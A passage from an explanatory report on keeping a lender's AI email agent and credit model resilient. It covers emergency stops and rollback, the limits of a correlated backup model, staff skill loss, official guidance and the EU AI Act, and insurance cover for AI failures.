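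The lender also needs to be able to stop each system and return to an earlier version. To stop the agent, the lender has to cancel its keys, because closing the inbox doesn't end a task already under way. Someone on duty must be allowed to do this without asking a manager first. Participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The lender can therefore add an automatic stop that triggers if, for instance, the agent requests ten changes of bank details in an hour when it usually requests one or two.

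To return to an earlier version, the lender needs the old model, instructions and settings, plus a list of the records the agent changed while it was misbehaving. The lender has to ask its vendor how long the old version will remain available. The old version may still have a weakness that the new one fixed, in which case the lender should run it with fewer permissions. The lender should practise both stopping the agent and restoring the old version before the agent goes live, and again after each major change.

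### Why a second model is a weaker backup than it looks

Suppose the lender finds a backup agent with a different LLM, and each agent gets 5% of emails wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of emails. When the errors have a correlation r, the formula is

chance that both are wrong = p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and r = 0.5, this is 0.0025 + 0.02375, or about 2.6%, more than ten times the independent figure.

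| Error correlation | Both wrong | Share of the first agent's errors that the second repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

How much the correlation matters depends on why the lender needs the backup. During an outage it makes no difference, because the second agent works alone and gets 5% of emails wrong, just as the first did. But if the lender has switched off the first agent because it was giving wrong answers about late fees, for example, the second may well be wrong about late fees too.

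The correlation also matters if the second agent checks the first. Suppose each email has only two possible answers, and staff review every email the agents disagree on. The first agent gets 50 out of 1,000 emails wrong. The second catches 24 of these and misses 26. It also raises 24 false alarms, where the first agent is right and the second is wrong. Staff therefore review 48 emails a day and correct 24 of them.

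To find the real correlation, the lender needs to test the backup on emails that the first agent answered wrongly. It can collect 100 of these, run the backup on them and count how many the backup also gets wrong. If the backup gets about half of them wrong, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. A random sample would need about 2,000 emails to include 100 failures.

The 100 failures should come from randomly chosen replies that staff checked, not from complaints, because customers rarely complain about mistakes in their favour. The staff who mark the backup's answers shouldn't see which agent wrote them.

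The organisation also has to test the backup on some emails that the first agent answered correctly. Testing on correct decisions is especially important for a credit model, because a backup that refused every applicant would avoid every bad loan the first model made and get a perfect score in a test on those loans alone. The lender should repeat the test whenever either vendor changes its model.

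### Staff who can still do the work

If both agents fail, employees have to answer the emails themselves. If ten employees can each handle 60 emails a day, they can answer 600 of the 1,000 that arrive, and the backlog grows by 400 a day. The lender therefore decides in advance which emails to answer first, such as reports of fraud and requests from people who can't make a payment. For loan applications, it can use a simple written rule to decide on small loans and ask people who want larger ones to wait.

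The ten employees will also have had less practice since the agent took over. The best-known evidence that this may matter comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors carried out without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

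The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But doctors and patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so changes in the patients, the season or something else at the centres could have contributed to the fall. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also cautioned against concluding that the AI alone caused it.

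A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI system, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
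| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using it than before they started. The Polish study estimated that doctors' odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31%. In the Norwegian trial, the confidence interval for experienced doctors runs from a 24% fall in the odds to a 12% rise, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate seems unlikely there. But the two studies measured different things, and the experienced Norwegian doctors had each done only about 180 procedures with the AI.

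The evidence that people lose skills is therefore mixed, and neither study involved office work. But practice takes little staff time. The lender can send 5% of emails, chosen at random, to staff who answer them without seeing the agent's draft. That is 50 a day, or five per person. This keeps staff familiar with the work and the systems they would need in an outage, and lets the lender keep comparing its staff with the agent. Underwriters can do the same with a few loan applications each week.

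### Guidance and legal duties

Most official guidance on these steps is voluntary, and much of it is unfinished. NIST publishes a list of known attacks on machine learning and defences against them, which buyers can use to ask vendors precise questions. The latest final edition is from March 2025. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December. The announcement uses "SI", for super intelligence, which is the Trump administration's term for AI.

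NIST is also adapting its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the part on securing AI systems includes AI that handles customers' initial enquiries, so it fits the lender's email agent well. The comment period ended on 30 January 2026, but NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" in November.

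Guidance on what to do after something goes wrong is less developed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced on 2 November, lists updating the agency's incident-response guidelines as future work and says that developers, the organisations that deploy their models, and users need clearer responsibilities. Until then, the lender has to specify in its contracts who must report an attack, to whom, and how quickly.

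The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the NCSC published joint *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023 with agencies from other countries. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and daily operation. They are written for providers of AI systems, including firms that build on another company's model, so they apply to the lender if it assembles its own email agent.

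The European Union's AI Act is binding, and Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. It specifically mentions data poisoning, adversarial examples and backup plans. Models that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

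If the lender operates in the EU, Article 15 of the AI Act will mainly bind the vendor of its credit model. An agent that only answers routine email probably doesn't count as high-risk, even though it's easier to attack than the credit model. The lender therefore can't use the Act's categories to decide where to spend its security budget.

### What insurers exclude and cover

The lender's existing insurance may not cover mistakes by the agent, because some insurers have begun to exclude them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities.

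Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the policy began. The lender would need the test results described above to show how well its agent performed at that point.

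Losses that hit many clients at once are hard to insure at a price anyone would pay. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 lenders, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The expected cost is $10 million a year, or $10,000 per lender. If the losses are independent, $19 million will cover the year's claims in at least 199 years out of 200. If all the lenders use the same AI agent and fail together, the insurer will face no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in claims in the other.

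The insurer has to keep that money available. If holding capital costs 5% a year, the $9 million it needs beyond the expected cost when losses are independent adds $450 to each lender's premium, making it $10,450. If the lenders fail together, the insurer needs $990 million beyond the expected cost. That adds $49,500 and makes the premium $59,500, although each lender's own risk is the same. An insurer that can't charge that much may exclude failures of shared services or cap what it pays for any single event. Spreading its customers over several AI providers would help, but it would have to know which models they all use, and the lender found that hard to establish even for one company.

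The lender should therefore ask whether its cyber policy covers a failure at a supplier's supplier, and how long a failure must last before the policy pays. Waiting periods of around eight hours are common for lost business, and a policy with one that long would not have paid for business lost during Claude's outage on 3 September 2026, which lasted less than three hours.
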